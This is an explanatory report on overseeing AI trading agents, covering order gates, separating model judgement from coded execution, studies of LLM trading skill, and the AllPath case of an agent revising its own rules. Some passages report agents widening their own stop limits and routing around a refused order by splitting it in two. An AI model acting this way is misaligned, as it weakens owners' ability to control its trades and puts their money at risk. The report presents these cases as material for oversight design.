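Wrong data can defeat a correct limit. If the price feed shows ROAR at $5 when it really trades at $50, a market order for 1,000 shares looks like a $5,000 purchase but costs $50,000. The gate could avoid this by accepting only limit orders and using the limit price to calculate their value. In the experiment by Yıldız and colleagues, a statistical model decided each day whether the market was in a crisis. The allocator's perfect record holds only if those labels were right, because the code would have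 enforced the wrong rules on a mislabeled day.

False news is harder to deal with because the resulting order can be valid in every field, so the gate can only limit the damage. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) points out that a loss limit outside the model caps how much one unverified item can change the portfolio. In the example account, a false story about ROAR can lead the agent to put at most $10,000 into the stock.

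A gate also misses trades in accounts it can't read. If the owner of a Robinhood agent account already holds $60,000 of ROAR elsewhere, a gate that reads only the agent's account will still allow another $10,000. The owner could give the gate read access to the other accounts, or divide the limit among all the accounts in advance.

The SEC describes the second method for brokers. A broker that allows a customer $1,000,000 in total across five exchanges may set a limit of $200,000 at each, but it may not raise the limit at one exchange because the customer has used less at another. An owner with agents at two brokers could similarly allow each agent $5,000 of ROAR. The total would stay within $10,000 even if the two gates exchanged no information, but neither agent could buy $6,000, even if the other held none.

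## Does it help to separate slow judgement from fast execution?

A gate keeps an agent's orders within limits, but an owner still has to decide how much of the trading inside those limits to leave to the model. One proposal is to give the model only the slow decisions. The argument goes like this:

1. Language models add most where a decision depends on text and context, such as whether a lawsuit threatens a company's main product.
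2. Their reasoning takes seconds or minutes, and prices move in the meantime.
3. People can specify most of the fast actions beforehand, such as selling ROAR if it falls to $45.
4. The model should therefore choose the plan, and ordinary code should carry it out.

An owner benefits only if the model's plans are also good and stay good while the code follows them. Experiments support the claims about speed fairly well, but there is much less evidence that models have trading judgement worth protecting from delay.

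### Judging a tender while the market moves

Cheng, Granger and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Not Algorithms*, tested the trade-off in a simulated market that keeps moving while the agent reasons. Agents based on leading models had to judge tenders (private offers to trade a large block of shares at a set price before a deadline) and then trade out of the resulting positions. The researchers varied how much the agents reasoned and how fast the market moved.

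Suppose somebody offers an agent 20,000 shares at $49.60 while the stock trades at $50. The agent would make $8,000 if it could sell them all at $50, but selling that many shares lowers the price. If it sells at an average of $49.80, it makes $4,000, and at an average of $49.50, it loses $2,000. The agent has to judge how much the market can absorb, accept before the deadline, and sell before the price falls.

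Extra reasoning made the agents better at choosing tenders and at execution that depends on market conditions. But it also slowed them down, so they got stuck with positions they needed to unwind and tried to accept tenders that had already expired. Whether the extra reasoning was worth the delay depended on the speed of the market.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the agents with a conventional algorithm whose every decision was coded beforehand. The agent became competitive with this algorithm when it only judged the tenders, while code did the calculations in advance and unwound the positions.

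The number of decisions probably explains much of this. Accepting a tender takes one decision, and the model can spend a few seconds on it if the deadline is further off. Selling 20,000 shares in lots of 500 takes 40 decisions, or almost seven minutes if the model needs ten seconds for each. In a student trading exercise with similar tenders at the Rotman School of Management, where Cheng works, a whole round lasts five minutes.

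A program with no language model was still competitive with the best design. The experiment therefore supports taking execution away from a model, but it gives little reason to add a model to a program that already works. The task may also understate what a model can contribute, because a tender mostly involves prices and quantities. A model's advantage should be larger when the value of the shares depends on information in a document.

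### Using models to write the trading program

*Trade in Minutes!* takes the split further with TiMi, a system in which models build the trading program but play no part in running it.

One model looks for patterns in market data such as trading volume and price swings, and proposes general strategies. Another adapts these strategies to each market and chooses the initial settings. A third writes the program.

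The program then trades in a simulation. A fourth model collects the cases in which the program had trouble and turns them into a mathematical problem of finding the settings that perform best without breaching the risk limits in those cases. If new settings aren't enough, the models replace some of the program's functions. They change the strategy only as a last resort.

After these tests, the program goes live. Every few minutes, it picks markets with enough trading volume and price movement, places limit orders at several levels around the latest price, and closes positions in stages at preset profits and losses. It never calls a model, so it reacts about as fast as conventional trading programs.

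This also saves money if the program trades often. Suppose having a model decide each trade costs $0.50, while developing a program costs $200 and running it costs $0.001 per trade. The program becomes cheaper overall at 401 trades.

In live trading from January to April 2025, TiMi's annual rate of return was 6.4% in US share-index futures, 8.0% in major cryptocurrencies and 13.7% in smaller ones. TradingAgents, which calls its models for every decision, earned 4.8%, 5.4% and 5.5%. Four months is a short test, and TiMi's drawdown in the smaller cryptocurrencies reached 32.8%, compared with 28.3% for TradingAgents.

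In a backtest on 2024 data, a simple trend-following rule earned more than TiMi in two of the three markets. TiMi's models came out around the end of that year, so their training data may have covered part of the test period.

TiMi uses no news, which *Trade in Minutes!* argues is often late or misleading, especially for retail investors. TiMi uses its models for programming and mathematics instead, so it does not support the claim that models are most useful for reading text.

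### Errors in the translation

A sound plan can turn into a faulty program. This happened in several versions of TiMi when its researchers removed parts of the system and tested the rest on 2024 cryptocurrency data.

| Version | Annual return | Maximum drawdown | Live deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 20.9% | 15.3% | Stable |
| One strategy for all markets | 15.2% | 28.4% | Stable |
| Only the settings improved | 12.5% | 16.3% | Inconsistent logic |
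| First program, not improved | 1.1% | 25.1% | Unstable |

The first program was unstable when run. Adjusting only its settings raised the simulated return, but the settings no longer matched the code, which made the program unsuitable for live trading.

A program can also run without errors and do the wrong thing. Suppose the plan is to sell ROAR if it falls 10% below its purchase price of $50, but the code measures the fall from the previous day's close. If the stock loses 3% a day, it drops below $45 on the fourth day, when the plan calls for a sale. After ten days the price is about $37, and the program still hasn't sold because no single day's fall reached 10%.

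The program will repeat this error every time, whereas a model that misreads an instruction once may read it correctly the next time. But the owner can find the program's error before risking any money by testing the rule on invented prices. Once somebody corrects the code, the same prices will always produce the right order, which a model can't guarantee.

The owner should choose the test prices, or at least check them. If the model misinterprets the plan and also writes the tests, the tests may contain the same mistake.

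### A monthly recommendation for a faster trader

The fast part of the system can be trained instead of following a fixed set of rules. In *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading*, Darmanin and Vella (2025) combined a language model with a trading agent trained by reinforcement learning on past prices.

Once a month, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini received prices, company accounts, economic data, option prices and news with the names removed. For each stock, it recommended owning or shorting it, with a confidence from 1 to 3. Code turned each recommendation into a number between −1 and 1, closer to zero if the model was less certain, so a confident recommendation to short might become −0.9. The trader received this number along with its usual market data and made the individual trades.

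The researchers tested the system on six large US technology and consumer stocks from 2018 to 2020.

| Average of six stocks | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Trader with monthly recommendations | 1.10 | 31% |
| Trader alone | 0.64 | 36% |
| Monthly recommendations alone | 1.03 | 35% |

The trader performed much better with the recommendations, but using it added little over following the recommendations alone. For Apple and Meta, following the monthly recommendation without the trader gave a better Sharpe ratio than combining the two.

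In December 2018, the model strongly recommended shorting Apple, and in January it strongly recommended buying. The trader kept its long position while the price fell. It had learned to avoid short positions, partly because the stocks in its training data had mostly risen and partly because of how its rules limited leverage. The model's recommendation was a monthly number, only one of the trader's many inputs, so nothing required the trader to follow it.

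If the model is supposed to set the plan, code has to enforce the plan, for example by blocking purchases in a month when the model recommends shorting. That would have helped in December 2018, but it would also hold the trader to the model's bad recommendations.

The result probably overstates the quality of the model's judgement. GPT-4o mini came out in 2024, so its training data covers the test years. Darmanin and Vella also compared five prompts on data from 2018–2020, then used the best one in the combined system, which they tested on the same years. With the simplest prompt, the recommendations alone had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55, lower than the trader's.

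### Could a faster model do both jobs?

Models keep getting faster, which weakens the case for keeping them out of execution. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) built a high-frequency trading test around the trade-off between speed and quality, as larger models generally gave better answers but took longer. This trade-off should ease as hardware and models improve.

For some tasks, models may already be fast enough. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses models to split one large order into smaller ones. The simplest method trades the same amount every minute. In the paper's system, a planning model decides which parts of the trading period should get more of the order, and an executing model adjusts the amount each minute by at most half.

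On April 2026 data from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, the version with DeepSeek V4 Flash got prices 1.02 basis points (hundredths of a percent) better than trading in equal amounts did, or about $10 on an order of $100,000. The plan alone gained 0.66 basis points, and the minute-by-minute adjustments alone gained 0.40. So leaving all execution to fixed code can give up a small improvement.

However, the simulation probably overstates the models' performance. An order can fill at the same prices the model has just received, so the model's thinking time doesn't affect the price, and the order fills completely whatever its size. The 95% confidence interval for the full system is also wide, from 0.15 to 2.12 basis points. Although the model works minute by minute, code limits how far it can depart from the schedule.

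A faster model gives the price less time to move before the agent trades. If a stock's moves are independent, the typical move grows with the square root of time. As a rough estimate, a stock that typically moves 1% in an hour would move about 0.26% during four minutes of reasoning, or $26 on a $10,000 order. During two seconds, it would move about 0.024%, or $2.40. A model that is 120 times faster therefore reduces the typical price change by a factor of about 11. Some of these changes will favour the agent, but even those make the outcome harder to predict.

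Even a very fast model would be harder to test than a program, and more expensive to run. Speed helps a trader mainly by making it faster than other traders, who can use the same models. If they all react faster to a falling price, they can make the fall worse, as happened in the simulated market of 400 agents.

The boundary between model and code should therefore depend on the task. A model that answers in two seconds could reasonably decide how to spread a large order over an afternoon. A stop-loss should stay in code because it requires no further judgement once the owner has chosen the price.

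### Is the model's judgement any good?

Separating judgement from execution protects an owner from slow trades, but it can't make a bad plan profitable. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested the quality of agents' plans in 91 runs with six models from four companies. The runs covered the 2020 crash and rebound, a falling market in 2022, and a rising one from January to November 2026.

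Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. If shares rise by 12%, an account with half its money in an index fund earns about 6% from them without any skill. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the account earned from the market and from common investment styles, such as favouring growth stocks or recent winners.

Each agent could buy any of 56 large US stocks. After every fifth trading day, it received prices, indicators and recent headlines, and its orders filled the next morning. Wang showed agents only headlines that had already been published, and in most runs hid company names and dates.

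| Total return | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (lowest to highest average) | +0.9% to +25.4% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| Fund that tracks the S&P 500 | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 stocks | +40.1% | −12.4% | +11.4% |
| Trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

All six models lost less than the index fund on average in 2022, but this is weak evidence of skill because the agents held only 44% of their money in shares that year and so had less to lose. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. In the median run, exposure to the market and to investment styles accounted for 78% of the return.

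One year of trading is too short to detect modest skill, so Wang also examined each decision by replacing its stock with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, compared with the 50th expected from an agent with no skill.

The agents timed the 2020 crash poorly. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak on 19 February and 14% at its low on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back to only 42%. Selling on the way down spared them some losses, but they missed much of the recovery. Only one of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, beat the index fund that year.

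The agents decided about once a week, so the problem was the decision to sell and the slow return to the market, not the speed of execution. A program that carried out the same plan perfectly would also have sold near the bottom.

### What agents gained from reading the news

The argument's first premise is that models are valuable because they can read. In Wang's tests, the five models that traded regularly favoured stocks with good news, but good news was almost unrelated to a stock's return over the following week.

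Wang then ran two of the models without headlines, and their total return changed by an average of −0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.4 to +2.7). When they received headlines about the wrong companies, it changed by −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1). These intervals are consistent with a modest benefit from news, but an agent that gains a lot from reading headlines should do clearly worse with the wrong ones.

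Most of the usable information may already be in the price. In 2026, earnings news and company forecasts moved ten heavily covered stocks by an average of 0.40% within about an hour. Wang found no profit distinguishable from chance in trading after that hour, once costs were included. This is awkward for the proposal because public news about large companies needs interpretation, but its value seems to disappear before a slow plan can use it.

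Delays were harmful in *LiveTradeBench*, but this doesn't contradict Wang's result. An agent can respond sensibly to current prices and still earn no more than its market exposure would explain.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three models rank the same 100 US stocks on 241 trading days in 2024. They varied only the amount of reasoning, then simulated buying the ten highest-ranked stocks and shorting the ten lowest. Models that reasoned longer had equally current information and traded just as soon, so delay couldn't have hidden any benefit from the extra reasoning.

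None of the nine full-year comparisons established a gain of even 0.25 basis points a day, or about 0.6% a year. When Chen and Wang repeated some of the tests, low reasoning reduced DeepSeek's daily return with disguised news by 9 basis points compared with no reasoning. Most of the other results were too uncertain to rule out a benefit.

In the tender experiment, by contrast, extra reasoning helped. This may be because an agent can work out much of a tender's value from prices and quantities it already has, but can't work out next week's news from the same data.

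These studies have important limits. Wang and Chen and Wang mostly used small and mid-sized models, much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. Wang's agents had no tools for doing their own research, and large US companies are probably the hardest place to find something other investors have missed. A stronger model that spends an hour on a small company's accounts might do better, but the present evidence gives little reason to rely on that without testing it first.

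### A smaller job for the model

Wang recommends that people supply the strategy and let the agent carry it out, which is almost the reverse of the original proposal. The agents followed rules well. When GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt included a rule to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or risky markets, the share of its money in stocks fell by 30 percentage points on average.

But that rule hardly needs a language model. Ordinary code had already calculated the label in the prompt that described the market as uncertain or risky. A few more lines of code could have enforced the cash limit without relying on the model to comply.

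The cost of model calls matters a great deal for small accounts. Suppose each call costs $0.10. Calling the model weekly would cost about $5 a year, or 0.5% of a $1,000 account, while calling it every five minutes during US trading hours would cost almost $2,000, nearly twice the value of the account. Duan (2026), in *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?*, similarly argues for judging agents by how well they turn their intelligence into profit, instead of ranking them by performance alone.

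The most defensible uses of the model are therefore helping an owner turn goals into a written plan, reading documents that would take the owner hours, and writing and testing the program, rather than choosing investments. An owner without a proven strategy for choosing stocks could use a simple benchmark, such as an index fund, and require evidence that the model does better after costs.

### Plans that go stale

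A program will keep following its plan after the reasons for it no longer apply. Even a sensible rule can reduce returns in some markets. In another of Wang's tests, a fixed requirement to keep 30% in cash improved GPT-5.6 Luna's return by 11.9 percentage points in the falling market of 2022, but reduced it by 21.4 points in 2020, when the market rebounded. *Strat-LLM* (2026) also found that the value of holding a model to a strict strategy depended heavily on market conditions.

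Calling the model more often doesn't necessarily keep the plan up to date. *EvolveTrade* (2026) ran an agent with a fixed set of instructions in three one-month periods, including a flat market and a sharp fall followed by a recovery. The agent ran a new analysis every trading day, but it relied on the same five measures on at least 90% of days in every period. It almost never calculated other measures that are standard for those market conditions. If the instructions tell the model what to look at, it may produce a new plan each day using the same measures, even when they no longer suit the market.

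Frequent calls can also cause needless trades, because a model may change its choice when nothing else has changed, as Claude Fable 5 did in 35% of Barton and colleagues' repeated tests. Suppose an agent replaces its whole portfolio on 35% of calls without any new information, and that selling the old holdings and buying new ones costs a total of 0.2% of the account. It would waste about 3.6% of the account a year with weekly calls and almost 18% with daily calls.

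### When to call the model again

A plan should have expiry conditions. For example, a plan to buy up to 100 shares of ROAR at $49 or less could expire at the end of the week, or earlier if the company publishes its results or the price leaves the $44 to $56 range. The deadline limits how long a forgotten plan can run, and the other conditions end it sooner if a change casts doubt on the original analysis.

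Code can check all of these without a model. *AllPath*, for instance, describes a system where code checks the trading rules every 15 to 60 minutes and a person has to reactivate any rule that has fired.

When the ROAR plan expires, the program should cancel the open buy orders but keep the stop-loss at $45 on any shares it has already bought. Otherwise, those shares would lose their protection when the plan is least reliable.

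How long a plan should remain in force depends on the reason for the trade. A plan based on a company's debts may last until the company next publishes its accounts, while one based on this morning's headline may be useless by lunchtime. If a plan would be out of date before the model could finish writing it, the owner should either put a fixed rule in code or skip the trade.

To avoid needless trades, the program can ignore small changes to the plan. If the old plan put 20% of the account into ROAR and the new one puts in 19%, the program doesn't trade. For a larger change, the program could require the model to identify a specific new fact, such as a profit warning, which code or a person can then check against the company's announcement.

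A sudden market fall is the most obvious reason to call the model again, and probably one of the most dangerous. Wang's agents sold most of their shares during the 2020 crash, and many agents triggered at the same price could all sell together. It is safer to decide on the response while the market is calm. For instance, the plan could stop all purchases after a 10% market fall, keep the existing holdings, and allow the model to prepare a summary for the owner but not to sell.

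## How well can people set and revise the frame?

A plan for a market crash protects an account only if the owner chooses sensible limits while the market is calm and leaves them alone when prices fall. Studies of traders and of people supervising AI agents suggest that many owners would struggle with both.

### Three jobs for a person

A person can approve each order, set limits in advance, or review the changes that an agent proposes to its own rules.

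| Job | Time available | What the person needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an order | Seconds to hours, while the price moves | The exact order, the current price, the account's holdings and the largest possible loss |
| Setting limits in advance | As long as the person wants | The owner's goals and finances, and the worst loss the limits would allow |
| Reviewing a rule change | Usually until the next market open | The rule now in force, the proposed wording and the agent's reason |

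Human approval suits agents that trade rarely. If an agent rebalances once a month, its owner can spend an evening reviewing ten orders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that nobody can review a decision due within a second. It suggests that irreversible, large or unfamiliar actions might deserve a person's approval.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define control as something people exercise either beforehand or in real time. Under this definition, a preset limit counts as control even if the owner is asleep when it blocks an order. Setting limits in advance is difficult because the owner has to anticipate the agent's bad orders.

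A rule change can usually wait until morning, but it affects trading for longer than a single order does. An agent with an approved order for 10 shares of ROAR buys them once, but with an approved rule to buy 10 shares after every 2% dip, it can keep buying for months.

### AllPath: an agent that revises its own rules

*AllPath* gives the most detailed description of people reviewing rule changes. Tian Zhang, who wrote it with Meng Li, has run its trading agent since August 2026 on a paper account, which trades pretend money at live prices. A second account copies Zhang's real holdings but never sends an order.

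Each strategy is a file with four main parts: the reason for the investment, the rules for buying and selling, a setting for whether orders need approval, and a status that determines whether the system monitors the strategy. After the market closes, Claude Opus 5 reviews the day and can propose a new version of the reason and the rules. It can't place orders during this review, and it can use its research tools only a limited number of times.

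From 11 to 27 August, every change from the nightly review needed Zhang's approval. Zhang approved four of the six proposals and refused two.

One of the approved changes repaired a limit that had never worked. The Nvidia strategy was supposed to stop buying once the holding reached a certain share of the account. The file gave one cap as 12, meaning 12%, but the system measured holdings as decimals (0.2 for 20%), so every holding was below the cap. The agent noticed this and proposed caps of 0.16 and 0.2.

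Both refusals concerned chip stocks that had risen above the strategy's planned purchase prices. The agent proposed buying near the current price instead, and in one case also wanted to raise the cap on the position. The proposals passed every code check, but Zhang refused them, believing that chip stocks move in cycles and would come back down. No code check could have settled that disagreement. The paper doesn't report the account's returns, so it's unclear who was right.

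From the evening of 27 August until 2 October, the system automatically applied changes from the nightly review if they passed the code checks. All 56 passed and were applied, usually within two minutes. If the account had fallen by a set amount from its peak, the system would have gone back to asking for approval, but this never happened. Changes proposed in chat still needed Zhang's approval. Zhang approved 53 of those 57 changes and refused one, and newer drafts replaced the other three.

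The automatic changes included 19 new rules, and Zhang removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. On 31 August, for example, the agent gave four strategies a rule for exiting options, and Zhang removed it from all four on 8 September.

| Who or what checked | What it caught |
|---|---|
| Code | No faulty rule changes, but three outdated drafts and a corrupted price quote |
| The agent's nightly review | Position caps that had no effect |
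| The owner | Two proposals before they applied, 11 rules afterwards, and several faults in the system itself |

*AllPath* interprets the later removals as oversight that was postponed rather than eliminated. That is fair, but a bad rule can still trigger trades until someone reviews it. With checks every 15 to 60 minutes, a rule that stays in place for eight days could trigger a trade at any of roughly 40 to 160 checks. Zhang may also have removed some rules for reasons other than agent error.

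### Strategies that nobody was watching

In the worst fault, all four live strategies had the status "draft" for several days. The system monitors only active strategies, so their stop-losses were off, even though every page displayed the strategies normally. All the code checks passed because they checked orders and rule changes, and none of those was faulty.

Zhang found the problem by hand. The pages now carry a "not monitored" label where it applies, and they show when the system last checked prices.

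In another case, the broker's reply looked like a success but contained no order number. The system recorded the orders as submitted and used up five one-time rules on trades that didn't exist. Zhang noticed this while reading the trading journal.

The study covers one system with one owner, who also wrote the paper, over seven and a half weeks. The market changed between the two periods, so the comparison can't establish whether approval or automatic revision is safer. Zhang also risked no real money, and someone who is losing real money may be more careful or may panic. The study does show that a person can catch things that code misses, at least when that person built the system and reads its logs.

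### Changing the strategy but not the authority

AllPath's agent may change a strategy's reason and rules, but never its approval setting or its status. If the agent could switch "ask first" to "trade automatically", one bad revision would remove the check on every later order. If it could change the status, it could turn off its own stop-loss. Only a person can change the caps on order value and the number of trades a day.

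This protection has a gap because the automatic revisions could widen a limit, which only people may do in a human-set frame. When the revisions changed a strategy's stop (the price at which it would sell), they moved it closer to the market price in four cases and further away, which widens the limit, in five.

A stricter version would automatically apply only changes that reduce the possible loss. On the 40 ROAR shares bought at $50, moving the stop from $45 to $47 cuts the intended maximum loss from $200 to $120, so that change could apply at once. Moving the stop to $40 raises the loss to $400, so that change should wait for the owner's approval. The agent could still do some harm by setting stops so close that ordinary price moves trigger them, but requiring a minimum distance between the stop and the current price would prevent that.

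### What an approval screen has to show

Zhang took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on six rule changes, and the slowest decision took more than three days, over a weekend. Such delays are fine for a change of strategy but can spoil an order. According to the agent's notes, approvals on volatile stocks were delayed by 20 to 120 minutes. One rule was meant to sell shares in the chipmaker Micron above $1,050, but the sale went through at $1,038.

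An approval screen has to show the current price as well as the price that triggered the order. In a sample screen from *AllPath*, a rule to buy $2,000 of the chipmaker AMD below $155 fired at $154.62, but the price had risen to $164.15 by the time the owner looked. An owner who saw only the trigger price would probably approve the purchase even though it no longer met the rule's condition. The screen displays both prices, the 6.2% difference, the number of shares the money would now buy, and whether the market is open.

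The screen also has to compare a proposed rule with the current one. Suppose the agent drafts a change to the ROAR strategy on Monday, when the stop is at $45, and the owner raises the stop to $47 on Tuesday. If the owner approves the draft on Wednesday and the system replaces the whole file, the stop goes back to $45 without warning. Reviewers found such a fault in AllPath before it went live. The system now rejects a draft if the file has changed at all since the agent read it.

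### The case against relying on people

*Illusion of Control* argues that human oversight of AI in finance is often illusory, because people can't match the speed of automated markets or follow what complex systems are doing. Its historical cases are Knight Capital and the 2010 Flash Crash. It proposes circuit breakers that adapt to conditions, constraints that models must satisfy before use, and agents that monitor themselves and pass only ambiguous cases to a person.

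Besides the problem of speed, people tend to defer to machines, which psychologists call automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 1999 research in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

Repeated approval prompts make human review worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about AI agents that work with files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions go through without review, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. The Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings without scrolling down faced much the same problem.

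A person asked to review more orders can therefore catch fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent drafts 500 orders, of which five are bad. If the owner reviews only the 20 largest, which include four of the bad ones, and catches 90% of the bad orders among them, the owner stops 3.6 bad orders on average. If the owner reviews all 500 and loses enough attention to catch only 40% of the bad ones, the average falls to two. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a model of reviewers who get tired, though it didn't test this on people.

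A long record of approvals is also weak evidence that the owner trusts the agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, people may keep approving out of habit or fatigue, so software shouldn't treat repeated approval as permission to stop asking. The study also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. An owner who refuses a $10,000 purchase of ROAR should therefore check that the agent doesn't then propose two purchases of $5,000.

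Regulators have similar doubts. Breeden said relying on a person to check every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process, because checking individual outputs isn't enough.

Some large funds still keep people in charge of trades. Sury writes in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that the hedge fund Bridgewater requires a portfolio manager to approve any trade its system suggests, and that the funds getting AI right use models to read, flag and draft. A professional who makes a few large decisions, with time and a research team, is in a much better position than a retail customer who gets prompts on a phone.

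Experience may also help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. This seems a sensible way to use their attention, as long as the agent acts slowly enough for them to interrupt it.

### Deciding before the market moves

Most of these objections apply to a person who has to respond while the agent is trading. An owner who sets a $5,000 order limit before trading starts doesn't have to be faster than the market. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (2018) made this argument before language-model agents existed. It described limits of this general kind as a way for people to oversee a system without doing so in real time, and used financial-market circuit breakers as an example.

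*Illusion of Control* is closer to this position than its title suggests. People have to choose a circuit breaker's threshold and a model's constraints, so most of the paper's proposal still relies on human decisions, made at a different time. Its suggestion that agents monitor themselves is weaker. DeepSeek and Gemini always sold in response to the false SEC headline, so they may well not have flagged it as ambiguous.

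In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested limits set in advance with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

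| | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviewed first | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Set standing rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The participants who set rules did worst, mainly because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask", which left the decision until a prompt appeared. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. They still felt as much in control as the other groups did.

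The participants had no money at stake, and their four categories were very broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride they had requested. Trading limits are numbers, so it is easier to write them in a way that settles each case in advance. "Reject any order above $5,000" leaves nothing to decide later, but a rule that the agent must ask about such orders brings back all the problems of approval.

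### Owners who move their own limits

A decisive limit still fails if the owner changes it at the wrong moment. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, studied 187,521 customers of an online broker that required a loss limit and a gain limit on every new position but let customers change both later.

Most traders planned sensibly at the start. The most common habit, among 46% of traders, was to set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, so that they would close losing positions early and hold winning ones. Once a position was losing money, however, the most common response was to move the loss limit further away. Counting leverage, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit, but closed with a loss limit 5.5 points larger than its gain limit.

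These customers mostly traded currencies with high leverage and held positions for a median of 3.6 hours, so long-term investors may well behave better. But Heimer and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with simple gambles. When participants could abandon their limits, most did. Yet they were as willing to start gambling as people with binding limits, which suggests they overestimated how well a limit they could change would restrain them.

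Hygentra's trading agents didn't widen their stops after losses, but the people who own such agents might. This is a serious problem for human-set frames, because if only people may widen the frame, it holds only as long as the owner doesn't loosen it after losses.

A waiting period for loosening limits should help. The broker could apply a tighter limit immediately but a looser one only after the next market close, or after a few days. The owner shouldn't need to loosen a limit urgently if the gate always allows trades that reduce risk. AllPath's value caps, for instance, never block closing an option position, because a cap that trapped the owner in a losing position would be dangerous.

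Firms can go further and give the decision to someone else. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends that a leveraged fund fix in advance the losses at which it will reduce its borrowing, and that someone independent of the portfolio manager set and review those thresholds. Retail owners don't have a risk department, so a delay enforced by the broker is probably their closest substitute.

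### Who answers for a loss inside the frame

In the ten-airline example, the account lost $30,000 even though the agent kept to its limits and the gate worked. People had exposed the account to this loss by deciding not to set a limit per industry.

CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) argues that responsibility for such a loss at a firm belongs to the people who designed, approved and oversaw the system, and that firms should approve risk limits through the same channels as their investment policy. *The Mills Review* (2026), a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, concludes that the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for parts of a firm, still applies to AI. It also warns that responsibility becomes harder to attribute as people delegate more.

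That seems right for firms, provided someone records who chose each limit and why. Otherwise the portfolio manager can blame the settings, and the engineer who entered them can say the manager never objected.

A retail owner usually bears the loss under the broker's terms. The owner is most clearly responsible for a limit they chose and understood, and less so if the broker supplied the default or offered a setting without explaining its risk. In the DXAP fleet, for example, most liquidations happened at the highest trading-frequency setting, which owners selected but the company designed. If the broker promised to enforce a limit and its gate failed, the broker should be responsible for the excess.

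Many customers may not realise how little protection they have. Mills reports that around 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, with limited awareness that they would lack formal routes to compensation.

### How often to review the limits

US and EU regulations require a yearly review, which is far too infrequent for an agent that can rewrite its own rules every night. AllPath's owner took about a week to remove unwanted rules, so a weekly review of the agent's changes seems a reasonable starting point. New rules could also expire after a week unless the owner confirms them. The previous version would then apply again, so that an expired stop-loss doesn't leave a position unprotected.

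The owner's limits need less frequent review, perhaps every few months and whenever something relevant changes, such as a large deposit or withdrawal, a new type of asset or a new model version. CFA Institute suggests that investment committees check how often an agent operates close to its limits, where people have overridden it, and how its behaviour changes with the market. If an agent is constantly at its 10% position cap, the cap may be too tight, or the agent may be treating it as a target.

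Reviews can also weaken a frame. CFA Institute warns of "governance drift", in which a firm widens limits to avoid interruptions and never tightens them again. Its example is the investment firm Two Sigma, which settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025 after a researcher changed live trading models without adequate oversight for nearly four years. An owner can guard against more gradual drift by giving every wider limit an expiry date, so that keeping it requires a new decision.
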